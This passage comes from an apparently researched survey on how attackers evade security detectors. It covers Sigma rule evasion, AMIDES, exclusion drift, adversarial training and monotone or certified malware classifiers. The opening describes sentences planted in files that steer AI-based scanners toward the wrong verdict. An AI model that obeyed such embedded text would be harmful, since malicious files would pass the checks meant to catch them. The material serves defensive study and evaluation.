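Unlike the effect of a word in the toy filter, the effect of a sentence can vary with the question, the file and the sentence's position in the file, and no table of weights shows how a given model will treat it. ESET attributes the weakness to the way these models process trusted instructions and untrusted content without a dependable boundary between them.

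Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. If a sentence steers 35% of runs and the runs are independent, a defender who tries the file three times has a 27% chance of seeing no effect at all. With ten runs, the chance is about 1%, but those runs test only one model with one question. Updating the model or rewording the question may change the result, even if the sentence in the file stays the same.

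### Why successful evasion is undercounted

A successful evasion triggers no alert from the classifier, so people learn of it only if another tool catches the file, a victim complains or a researcher goes looking. Nobody knows what fraction of evasions are discovered this way, so the number of known cases can't tell us the total.

The phishing data from July 2022 omit the most successful evasions, because the company's experts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain, not phishing pages that it confidently passed. The AI Incident Database collects published reports, such as Vice's on Cylance, so it also omits evasions that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself.

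Evidence also disappears before researchers can collect it. Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million reported phishing addresses, but their software could open only 6.1 million (39%), mostly because the rest had gone offline or could not be reached. The list also left out any phishing pages that nobody had reported.

Counts of software flaws can miss evasions of learned classifiers. Security teams track flaws by CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue, but CERT/CC's note on Cylance lists no CVE number. Ashkenazy and Zini did not consider their finding a software vulnerability, so they published it without warning the company.

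Attacks missing from the record may differ from the known ones. An expert looking at a phishing page can recognise a blurred logo as a trick, but might mistake a change calculated from a model for a slight flaw in the image. The record would then contain too few sophisticated attacks, and the finding that real attackers keep to simple methods would partly reflect which attacks people can recognise.

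Collections of samples can err in the other direction. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way, a wider category than the files Cisco Talos studied. Most were demonstrations, tests of security products or submissions by researchers. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers that the company's protection software monitors.

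## How does this compare with evading written rules?

Evasions of written rules also go uncounted, because a rule raises no alert when an attack gets past it. But anyone can read a public rule, so researchers can look for its gaps instead of waiting for a victim to complain. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues did this in *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) with rules from Sigma, a public collection that many organisations use. Sigma rules describe suspicious entries in computer logs, and each organisation converts them into the query language of its own alert software.

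### Testing 292 rules one at a time

The team took every Sigma rule that dealt with programs starting on Windows as of February 2021. These 292 rules made up 41% of the collection. They mostly examine the command line, the text that tells a computer which program to start and with what options.

For each rule, the researchers read its condition and any threat reports it cited. They carried out the harmful action on a Windows 10 test system and checked that the rule matched. Then they looked for another version of the command that did exactly the same thing but didn't match the rule. They counted an evasion only if it set off no additional rule.

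| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion seemed possible, but the team could not confirm it | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

A partly evaded rule lists alternative signs of an attack, and the researchers could avoid some but not all of them. A broken rule fails to detect what its author intended even when nobody tries to evade it. The maintainers fixed four of the broken rules after hearing from the researchers.

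Excluding the broken rules, the researchers evaded 129 of 280 rules, or 46%. If all the unconfirmed cases were evadable, the share would be 64%. It could be even higher, because failing to find an evasion does not prove that none exists.

All the evasions changed how a command was written but not what it did. Uetz and colleagues sort the changes into five kinds: insertion, substitution, omission, reordering and recoding. Because the rules were public, the researchers could run them on their own system and did not have to query anyone's detector. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, who could not read the filter, needed a median of at least 10,000 test mails.

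Defenders can read the rules too, but checking them takes a lot of work, so the team limited itself to one type of rule. It left 51 rules undecided, either because it lacked the software they concerned (mostly malware) or because a conclusive analysis would have taken too long.

The experiment does not show how often attackers evade these rules, and Uetz and colleagues found no reliable figures. They also use "evasion" more broadly than most work on learned classifiers does, counting attackers who happen to use a variant that a rule does not cover, even if they don't know the rule exists.

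### Why the maintainers cannot simply widen the rules

When someone finds a variant that a rule misses, the rule's author can add it to the condition. Uetz and colleagues still consider it practically impossible to repair the affected rules completely. Authors usually write a rule with one concrete attack in mind and do not foresee every variant of it. A condition that covered all the variants might be too complex to maintain or too slow to run.

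A broader condition also matches more harmless activity, which creates extra work for analysts. *Ruling the Unruly* measured this extra work, using regression models to compare rules that target similar threats. Rules that failed to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones also caused significantly more unnecessary work.

*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) proposes having software write the variants. Its system, ARMS, takes an existing rule, works out which other techniques an attacker could substitute on the organisation's infrastructure, and generates rules for them with the help of language models. Uetz and colleagues had criticised earlier systems of this kind for not adjusting the generated rules to a particular network, which may lead to too many false alarms. ARMS takes the network into account when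 it chooses the variants, but its rules could still raise false alarms because an attack technique that would work on a network can resemble what its users do every day.

### A learned model beside the rules

Uetz and colleagues propose countering evasion with AMIDES, a program that runs a learned classifier alongside the rules. The classifier looks for commands that resemble a rule without matching it. The rules still raise alerts, so the combined system catches everything they would have caught alone.

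AMIDES takes its harmful training examples from the terms that each rule searches for, and its harmless ones from the terms in commands recorded on the organisation's own network. The organisation therefore does not have to stage attacks to produce training data.

AMIDES gives rare terms more weight, using a standard formula called tf-idf. In its basic form, the value of a term t in a command is

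value(t) = (occurrences of t in the command) × log(N / n_t)

where N is the number of commands in the collection and n_t is the number that contain t. A term found in one command out of 1,000 gets a value of about 6.9 each time it occurs, while a term found in half of them gets about 0.7. A linear classifier then combines these values into a score, as the toy mail filter does with its words.

By default, the threshold is just above the highest score of any harmless command in the training data. An organisation that can tolerate N false alarms a day can lower the threshold until N × D harmless commands from D days of training data score above it.

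AMIDES also trains a separate classifier for each rule. When the main classifier flags a command, these classifiers rank the rules by how closely the command resembles them, and the analyst sees the top ten. The alert then includes the titles and descriptions that people wrote for those rules, which an ordinary classifier cannot provide.

### How well AMIDES did

The team used four weeks of records from an enterprise with more than 50,000 users, covering about 155 million program starts. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks, then tested it on the other two weeks together with 512 evasions, at least three for each rule they had evaded.

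AMIDES detected 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million harmless events. The evaded rule came first on its list of rules for 63% of the detected evasions and was among the first ten for 95%. A second classifier, trained on 461 recorded attacks that the rules had caught, also detected about 70% without false alarms. Training on the text of the rules therefore worked as well as training on examples of the attacks.

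The enterprise supplied only the harmless events. The researchers produced the evasions on a test system because running them in the enterprise would have been a security risk. They gave the classifier only the command line, since other fields, such as the computer's name, would have revealed which system an event came from.

The test probably favoured AMIDES in several ways. The enterprise's records came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related applications, with only 266 different program names among 155 million events. Ordinary office computers are likely to be more varied and less predictable. The researchers also used their experience of creating the evasions to design AMIDES's features, and one step in preparing the data removes characters that many of those evasions had inserted, so another team's evasions might be harder to detect.

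The absence of false alarms also depends on the threshold. Uetz and colleagues report that a lower threshold would detect 75% of the evasions, but about nine in ten alerts would be false. Over two weeks, there would be roughly 384 correct alerts and 3,460 false ones, or nearly 250 false alarms a day. Few organisations would see 512 evasions in two weeks, so in practice the share of correct alerts would be much lower.

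In a further test, the researchers added 10% to 30% of the evasions to the training data labeled "harmless", as could happen if nobody noticed them. Detection became significantly worse, although AMIDES still caught many of the remaining evasions without false alarms. Written rules do not have this weakness, because they are not learned from recorded events.

Uetz and colleagues did not test whether attackers could evade AMIDES. In principle, attackers could pad a command with harmless-looking terms, because the classifier adds up the contributions of individual terms. Uetz and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since the attacker has to keep the command working and gets only one attempt. The attacker would also have to evade the rule and the classifier at once, and the harmless half of the training data is private. These arguments are reasonable, but experiments on other detectors have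 shown that attackers can sometimes develop their evasions on a substitute model.

### Rules with learned weights

A learned model can also use the rules themselves as features. ModSecurity, a program that filters requests to websites, adds up the severity scores of the rules that a request matches, so it has a score and a threshold even though people wrote every condition. According to *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), experts assign the severity levels using their subjective view of how much damage each attack could do. The rule set it describes has 319 rules, 62 of them for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a website's database queries.

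*ModSec-Learn* (2024) replaces these severity scores with weights learned from traffic. At a false positive rate of 1%, this improved detection of SQL injection by more than 45%. An analyst can still tell what each feature means, which is seldom possible with a byte histogram. But the verdict now depends on a sum, so the analyst can no longer explain it by pointing to a single condition. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for many busy websites, where nearly all requests are harmless.

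### Exclusions that stay in place

When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For instance, an exclusion for a backup program prevents alerts about that program's normal work. An attacker who can make an attack meet the same condition can also evade the rule.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exclusions through nine years of Sigma's history. They examined all 8,234 revisions that changed what a rule looks for. For each revision they counted the exclusion conditions (E), the values listed in those conditions (V) and the conditions that select what to flag (S). They recorded an added exclusion if

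(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0), and ΔS ≤ 0

where Δ is the change from one version to the next. The part about V matters because maintainers often extend an existing list. This accounted for 31% of the additions, and a comparison of the rules' logical structure alone would have missed them. The part about S leaves out revisions that make a rule watch for something new and add an exclusion to keep the new part quiet.

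By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. The average number of exclusions added per rule, net of withdrawals, rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

To measure how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival. It allows for exclusions that are too recent to have lasted three years. The estimated share still in force after time t is

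S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here, nᵢ is the number of exclusions still under observation just before the i-th removal time, and dᵢ is the number maintainers removed at that time. The product covers all removal times up to t. If maintainers removed 2 of 100 exclusions at one time and later removed 1 of the 50 still under observation, the estimate would be 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%.

For Sigma, 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. About half of the removals came within six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted its review. They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

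Maintainers did not seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions either. Of the 71 exclusions that applied to the only rule in the collection for an attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) for techniques with several rules. The difference is not statistically significant, though with only 71 cases in one group the study could have missed a moderate effect.

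### How easily an attacker could use them

An exclusion is harmless if an attacker cannot meet its condition. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran checked this for 5,336 values that refer to a file's name or location. A process without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of them, often because the exclusion depends on a name that anyone can give a file. Satisfying another 33.0% would require permission to write to a protected folder.

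They also separated exclusions for a specific file from those covering whole folders or broad patterns. This suggests first reviewing the 12.3% that are both broad and open to an unprivileged process, while the 18.4% that are narrow and protected can probably stay as they are. A reviewer can tell which group a rule belongs to by reading its text, before anyone uses it.

One rule in the collection had gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force. Maintainers had only rewritten the other three in a slightly different form. Some of the 24 exempted entire folders of programs, and a comment in the rule asked users to replace these with the exact programs they needed. The exclusions had not changed for three and a half years. The maintainers had documented the gap, but every organisation that copied the rule without editing it copied the gap too.

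The study does not show that attackers have used any of these exclusions. It covers a public collection, and organisations may remove exclusions or add their own. The automatic test also makes mistakes. One of the two researchers checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and confirmed 48 (83%) of the 58 detected additions that could be judged. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 would be real. Withdrawals are subject to errors too, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran argue that the known blind spots of their test mostly make the ratio too low.

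For 27 of the 120 revisions, the researcher could not tell from the text whether the change had narrowed the rule. The old and new versions were both fully readable, but judging the effect required knowledge of the computers the rule would run on.

### Rules that go back and forth

Exclusions are only one kind of change to a rule. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) examined the same Sigma histories and a collection from Splunk, a company that makes log-analysis software. About 56% of the 6,859 rules had their detection logic changed at least once. Half of the changed Sigma rules had their first such change within 60 days, and half of the changed Splunk rules within 148 days.

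Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to infer the purpose of each change. In Sigma, it classed 41.3% of changes as attempts to detect more and 30.2% as attempts to reduce false alarms. The rest did both or had no clear direction. Among rules whose logic had changed, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in the Splunk collection had moved toward detecting more at some times and toward fewer false alarms at others.

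In Sigma, maintainers were quicker to reduce a rule's false alarms than to expand the rule. The median gap between two successive reductions was 32 days, compared with 125 days between two successive expansions. Maintainers typically took 44 days to follow an expansion with a reduction, and 74 days to follow a reduction with an expansion. This fits the idea that false alarms draw quick complaints, while missed attacks draw none.

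One Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by connecting two kinds of log entry. Its maintainers switched from a broad version, which could raise an alert on either entry alone, to a narrow one that required both, and then back. About 13 months later they tried a combination. Another rule detects programs running under false names. When its maintainers added a program to its list, they almost always had to add an exclusion too, because the legitimate copy would otherwise have triggered an alert.

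The purposes of the edits are less certain than the edits themselves. Long and Evans checked the model's answers for consistency and compared its description of each edit with the output of a separate program. Neither check shows what the maintainers intended or how many alerts the rule raised afterwards.

The two studies are consistent if rules gain exclusions and also come to detect new things. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule as narrower than at the start when it has gained exclusions. Such a rule may still catch more attacks overall, but neither study measured this.

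### What practitioners believe

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022, including analysts, engineers, researchers and managers. Ten used learned tools and rules together. Several said learned tools should not work alone, mainly because of false positives.

Most participants found the output of learned tools hard to interpret, but they did not consider rules strictly easier. A rule can be hard to follow when it is complex or when someone else wrote it. An analyst can read a rule's condition without knowing why its author chose it or what else it will match. One manager said that when an alert is unclear, analysts immediately look for the person who wrote the rule. A researcher checked new rules and new models in much the same way, by running them on historical data and looking for false positives.

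Participants thought rules were easier to evade, since an attacker can send traffic and work out what triggers an alert, while evading a learned tool took more expertise. They also saw poisoning as less of a problem for rules, because people write them by hand. Only four participants named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool, so these opinions come from a few members of an already small group. The Cylance case also casts doubt on the belief about expertise, since two people who said they were not AI experts found a bypass within a week.

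Mink and colleagues also heard that rules are quicker to repair. An engineer can add a clause to a rule, whereas a learned model needs many new examples and retraining. But one manager estimated that even a good rule lasts only 30 to 90 days, compared with 90 days to six months for a model.

Records from a commercial operations centre, reported in *Ruling the Unruly*, suggest that some rules last much longer. Over 390 days, the centre's rules helped to detect 42 incidents at two customers. In 10 of these, every rule that contributed had gone more than two years without an update. One rule, last updated in 2014, caught a different kind of infection from the one it was written for, because both generated internet addresses in a similar way. New rules also mattered, since four incidents would have gone undetected without a rule no more than a week old.

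### The two side by side

The success rates for rules and learned classifiers are not directly comparable because Uetz and colleagues counted rules for which they found at least one evasion, while Xu and colleagues counted malicious PDF files that they got past a classifier. The 512 evasions also cannot be used to compare AMIDES fairly with the rules, because the researchers chose evasions that the rules had missed.

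In the comparison below, "measured" means a study tested the point, and "argued" means the point rests on reasoning, a single case or practitioners' opinions.

| | Written rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How people find a gap | By reading the rule and testing variants of an attack (measured: Uetz and colleagues) | By altering inputs and watching the output, or by searching a copy or substitute (measured: Xu and colleagues; Biggio and colleagues) |
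| Whether an analyst can see it beforehand | Often, but some rules and revisions remain unclear even to experts (measured: Uetz and colleagues; Dhananjeyan and Kumaran) | Seldom; reading may raise a suspicion that only a test can confirm (argued) |
| How far one evasion generalises | To every organisation with the same rule, but not necessarily to other rules (argued) | Sometimes to many harmful files (measured: Skylight Cyber) and to other detectors (measured: Xu and colleagues) |
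| How people repair it | By editing the condition or adding a rule (measured: Long and Evans) | By collecting examples and retraining, or by adding a rule (argued: Mink and colleagues) |
| Side effects of the repair | A broader rule causes more work (measured: *Ruling the Unruly*); an exclusion may open a new gap (measured in the rules' text, not in attacks) | Retraining may bring back old false alarms or change other verdicts (argued) |
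| Proof of a fix | Possible for a stated set of variants, but nobody can list every variant (argued) | Tests cover only the inputs tried, and other evasions may remain (argued) |

Evasions generalise differently against rules and learned classifiers because each rule has its own condition, while a classifier applies the same model to every file. A command rewritten to avoid one rule may still match another, but material that lowers one file's score may lower the scores of many. Transfer between detectors can be one-sided, as it was between PDFrate and Hidost. Rules also share a weakness, since the same five kinds of change worked on 129 of them.

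The speed of repair also depends on what counts as a repair. Cylance's fix came within days, much faster than the interviews would suggest for a learned model, but CERT/CC expected it to leave other openings. A clause added to a written rule within minutes has the same limitation if it covers only the reported variant.

A written rule makes it easier to say exactly what a repair covers. With the toy rule, we can be certain that added words cannot undo a match. To be as certain about a real command line, we would need a complete list of every equivalent form of the command that Windows and the program accept. Uetz and colleagues doubt that anyone can write conditions to cover them all.

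## Which defences change the boundary, and what do they cost?

Nobody can list every way to alter a malicious file, so adding reported evasions to a detector one at a time leaves most of its boundary unchanged. Researchers have therefore tried to build classifiers against which whole kinds of alteration fail. Each of these defences has a drawback, usually missed malware or more false positives, and many protected much less than they appeared to in their first tests.

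### Why many defences looked better than they were

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated six of nine new defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, months before it took place. A second team, which also included Carlini, later defeated another thirteen, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues recount in *RS-Del* (2023).

Athalye and colleagues blamed obfuscated gradients for making some defences look stronger than they are. These defences add a step, such as rounding the input or changing it at random, that leaves an attack no useful gradient to follow. The attack then stalls, as Biggio and colleagues' attack did on neural networks with almost flat scores. An attacker who knows about the extra step can search in another way.

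A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker for detectors that use a second model to spot tampering. An oblivious attacker tries only to change the first model's classification, while an adaptive attacker also keeps the second model's score below its alarm threshold.

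Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-tested eight Android malware detectors, seven of which had some defence. In earlier tests against the most robust, PAD-SMA, 15 gradient-based attacks had success rates below 16.55%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's new attack succeeded against it 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and 94.56% of the time with no limit on changes. Against four detectors that use a second model to detect tampering, the new attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

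The defences seemed stronger in earlier tests partly because the attacks were poorly suited to Android data. Researchers had borrowed them from image recognition, where a pixel can change slightly, but the Android features are yes-or-no, so the attack has to round its result to one or the other. On a network with no defence, one borrowed attack succeeded 49% of the time with an older rounding method and 100% with a better one. These experiments changed only lists of features, so the attacks may succeed less often on real apps.

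Recent malware research does not always follow the rule. Several teams attack the defended detector with full knowledge of it, but some of the most impressive figures come from attacks that nobody adapted to the defence. An early example is CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), in which David Elkind trained a network to respond similarly to a file and a copy with random text added. This made the network harder to evade with random text, but Elkind did not test text chosen by an attacker, the kind that defeated Cylance's product.

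### Training on evasions

Adversarial training, or learning from altered inputs with their correct labels, looks for the model weights φ that achieve

min over φ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L( f_φ(x′), y ) ]

Here x is a training input with label y, Δ(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x, and L measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner part finds the alteration that the current model gets most wrong. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these worst errors.

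Suppose a scam in the toy mail filter example can be altered only by adding words. The version of each scam most likely to get past the filter then contains "meeting" and "regards". Once the training data include such scams, the two words no longer indicate honest mail, and their negative weights shrink. Adding them to a scam stops working, but the filter also loses a clue that helped it pass honest mail about prizes.

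Nobody can search all of Δ(x) for a real detector, so an attack program has to supply the altered inputs, and the protection depends on how good that program is. *REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, introduces one for Android malware. The program learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to test the result on the detector. Using only the detector's verdicts and at most twenty queries per app, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time, averaged over seven types of detector and many combinations of detector and practice model. Apps that it finished on a practice model and submitted without further changes evaded detection only 43.3% of the time.

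The researchers then used the program to harden detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full access to the detector and added the evasive apps it produced to the training data. For comparison, they hardened other detectors with APG, an older attack that always adds whatever lowers the score most. The figures below average the results for the seven detector types. F1 here runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

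| Attack used for hardening | Later success of REPLICANT | Later success of APG | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 80.4 |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |

APG repeatedly uses the same small set of additions, so detectors hardened with it resisted little else. Hardening with REPLICANT's more varied attempts gave broader protection, though APG still evaded one of the seven detectors 51.2% of the time.

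The drop in F1 also varied widely. A random forest lost only 1.5 points, while a linear detector with capped weights fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors averaged an F1 of 29.5 on unaltered apps, slightly better than the originals' 26.7.

A further experiment hardened the detectors against an attacker limited to half of the available code pieces. The hardened detectors held evasion to 8.7% when the attacker had the same half, but evasion rose to 91.3% when the attacker had the full set. A defender seldom knows everything an attacker can do, so this result is a better guide to protection in use than the 9.9%.

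Ordinary updates can also undo the hardening. Retraining hardened detectors every month on new apps improved F1 but raised evasion to 19.4%. Adding a round of hardening to each update reduced evasion to 0.6%, with almost no loss in F1. But the attackers in this test had learned their strategy on the original detectors and did not adapt to the new ones. Against such fixed attackers, hardened detectors without updates allowed only 0.1% evasion, compared with 9.9% when the attacker trained against them. An attacker who keeps learning would therefore probably evade the updated detectors far more often than 0.6% of the time.

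Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows detector designed to cope with changing malware. It turns each program into a picture and updates itself every month with 500 newly labelled programs. One attack had full knowledge of the detector and changed all the pixels by a small or a larger amount, without checking that any working program matched the result. The other altered real program files, kept them working and saw only the detector's score. Li and colleagues ran the attacks afresh against each hardened detector:

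| Hardened with | Small pixel changes succeed | Larger pixel changes succeed | File changes succeed | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| File changes to recent malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
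| File changes to old and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each kind of hardening protected against the attack used in training but hardly at all against the other. Even against the same kind of attack, training on small changes gave little protection against larger ones. Hardening on recent altered files offers the best trade-off in the table because it barely reduced detection. Its benefit is modest, though, since the file attack rarely evaded the original detector. The same attack evaded a different detector more than 90% of the time, so most of the original detector's resistance came from its design.

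### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

A monotone classifier rules out one kind of evasion without needing examples of it. Its score can never fall when someone adds a feature. The toy mail filter becomes monotone if we remove its two negative weights:

score = 2.0 × prize + 1.6 × award + 1.5 × urgent

The padded scam now scores 3.5, the same as before the sender added "meeting" and "regards". Adding words can never bring it below the threshold of 2.5.

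A monotone detector can learn that a feature makes a message more suspicious, but not that another feature makes it less so, which means the filter also has to ignore genuine signs that a message is legitimate. It still flags the 10 kinds of mail that the old filter flagged, including a colleague's urgent note about a meeting to award a prize, and now flags six more, for a total of 16 out of 32. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would reduce the 16 to 8, but the plain "prize, urgent" scam would then pass.

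Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a general version. Write P ≤ P′ if the attacker is able to turn program P into program P′. Suppose that no such change can lower any feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and that the score f never falls when features rise. If the detector flags P at a threshold τ, then

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

and it flags P′ too. The size of the change does not matter, which suits malware.

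Both conditions are necessary for this argument. The byte histogram in *EMBER* violates the first, because adding bytes of one value lowers the share of every other value, so a monotone score computed from such features provides no guarantee.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitably transformed features. The proof uses the robust detector's own scores to order programs, so an engineer cannot use it to find the right features before such a detector exists.

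### What a monotone detector gives up

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone Android detector that loses less accuracy than earlier monotone detectors, which lost a lot. Linear detectors and many neural networks start by adding up contributions from all features, so harmless material can cancel out harmful material. MalSets takes maximums instead of sums.

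A network first turns each feature of an app into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number that any feature has there. If S is the app's set of features, o is what an attacker adds, and r_j is the number kept at position j, then

r_j(S ∪ o) = max( r_j(S), r_j(o) ) ≥ r_j(S)

If an attacker adds code with values of 0.3 and 0.6 to an app with 0.9 and 0.2, taking the maximum in each position gives 0.9 and 0.6, so the strong evidence in the first position remains. The final score is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so adding code cannot lower it. When the detector used maximums but left the final layer unrestricted, an attacker with full knowledge still evaded it 96.5% of the time.

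MalSets also uses a general text model to interpret feature names, including names that did not exist during training. This matters because 85% of the distinct names in the test period never occurred in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 new labels, and tested them over 30 months up to December 2024. Five attacks could each add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an app. One of them, adapted to MalSets, had full knowledge of the detector. None succeeded against MalSets. The proof already implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software meets the proof's assumptions.

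The cost shows in F1 on unaltered apps:

| Type of detector | F1 without the restriction | F1 when monotone | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

All of these scores are low because apps changed a great deal over the test period. MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary unrestricted neural network, but 9.7 points lower than the unrestricted version of its own design.

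Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attackers alter their apps. In another test, an attacker altered all the malware, and the detectors learned from the altered apps at each monthly update. The unrestricted version's F1 fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps out of the updates. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases. An organisation that faced few deliberate evasions would catch more malware, or raise fewer false alarms, with the unrestricted version.

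If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one and a few more, any monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't catch the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when they use all feature names.

The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who can remove or disguise a suspicious part without breaking the malware may still lower the score. This danger is realistic, since most of the PDF files that Xu and colleagues used to evade Hidost had lost material and still worked. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone detectors had more provable protection against insertions, while detectors trained to withstand both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attacks. Monotonicity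 also does not prevent poisoning, because an attacker could put malicious features into harmless training samples.

### Spreading the weights

A defence can also change the boundary by limiting how much any single feature matters. If no weight in a linear detector is larger than c, changing k yes-or-no features moves the score by at most k × c. An input that scores 3 above the threshold might be three changes from the boundary when weights can reach 1, but is at least 15 away when they cannot exceed 0.2. Melis and colleagues found that evenly spread attributions tended to correlate with robustness, although the correlation was weak for some detectors.

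The best-known detector of this type, SecSVM, is a linear model with capped weights. *REPLICANT* compared it with an ordinary linear model when the attacker had practised on a similar detector. Random additions evaded the ordinary model 74.2% of the time and SecSVM 54.3% of the time. The trained attack evaded SecSVM almost as often as the ordinary model, 98.2% of the time against 99.1%. Herzog and colleagues' attacker with full knowledge evaded both models every time. Without an attack, SecSVM had a lower F1 than the ordinary model, 26.9 against 30.5.

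Capping the weights forces an attacker to add more features, which stops someone who guesses which ones to add but not someone who chooses them well. Adding more may also take little effort, since a single insertion in one of Xu and colleagues' PDF files changed 25 features. Spreading the weights helped more when combined with hardening. After 15 rounds of hardening with APG, REPLICANT still succeeded 99.9% of the time against the ordinary linear model, but only 48.4% against SecSVM.

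### Choosing features that an attack cannot shed

Cylance's repair removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Gimenez and colleagues tested this idea by choosing 40 features of Windows programs, such as the number of imported functions, whose values are hard to lower without the source code. They compared these with the much larger *EMBER* feature set.

In the table, detection quality is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious files that none of eight automated attacks could get past the detector.

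| Detector | Quality, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | Quality, *EMBER* | Robustness, *EMBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

The choice of features mattered more than the monotone restriction. On *EMBER*, where attackers can lower many of the features, the monotone trees were no more robust than the ordinary ones. With the 40 features, they were never evaded, but their detection was poor. The random forest lost 1.6 points of quality but became much more robust.

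Gimenez and colleagues also selected features without an expert choosing them by hand. They used 1,033 altered files to find the *EMBER* features whose values the attacks never lowered, and discarded the rest. A random forest trained on the features they kept had a quality of 95.2%, and no attack evaded it.

Their other method, ERDALT, combines features instead of discarding them. If an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns a linear layer L for which L(δ) is never negative for any known change δ to the features. Because L is linear, the same holds for any sequence of known changes:

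L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

A monotone network then computes the score. On *EMBER*, this raised a neural network's robustness from 82.0% to 96.0% and its detection quality from 91.6% to 93.0%.

These defences get good results and give up little, but they were tested only against automated tools that had 60 seconds per file. An attacker with the source code or more time may still be able to lower a feature that such tools never lower. The proof for ERDALT also assumes that the defender knows every kind of change the attacker can make, an assumption that failed in *REPLICANT* when the attacker gained new code pieces.

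### Guarantees up to a certain size

Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the verdict. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable method. A smoothed detector classifies many random variations of the input and returns the most common verdict. A small change to the input makes little difference to the collection of variations, so it can change only a limited share of their verdicts.

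For images, the variations usually come from adding random noise to the pixels. Adding noise makes little sense for a program, whose bytes are codes and whose length can change. Huang and colleagues instead delete bytes at random, and their guarantee covers bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

Suppose each byte has a probability p of deletion, and an attacker replaces r bytes. If all r happen to be among the deleted bytes, the attacker's change has vanished from that variation. This happens with probability p^r, so the attack can change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. If a share μ of the variations of the original file count as malicious and a majority decides, the verdict is safe as long as

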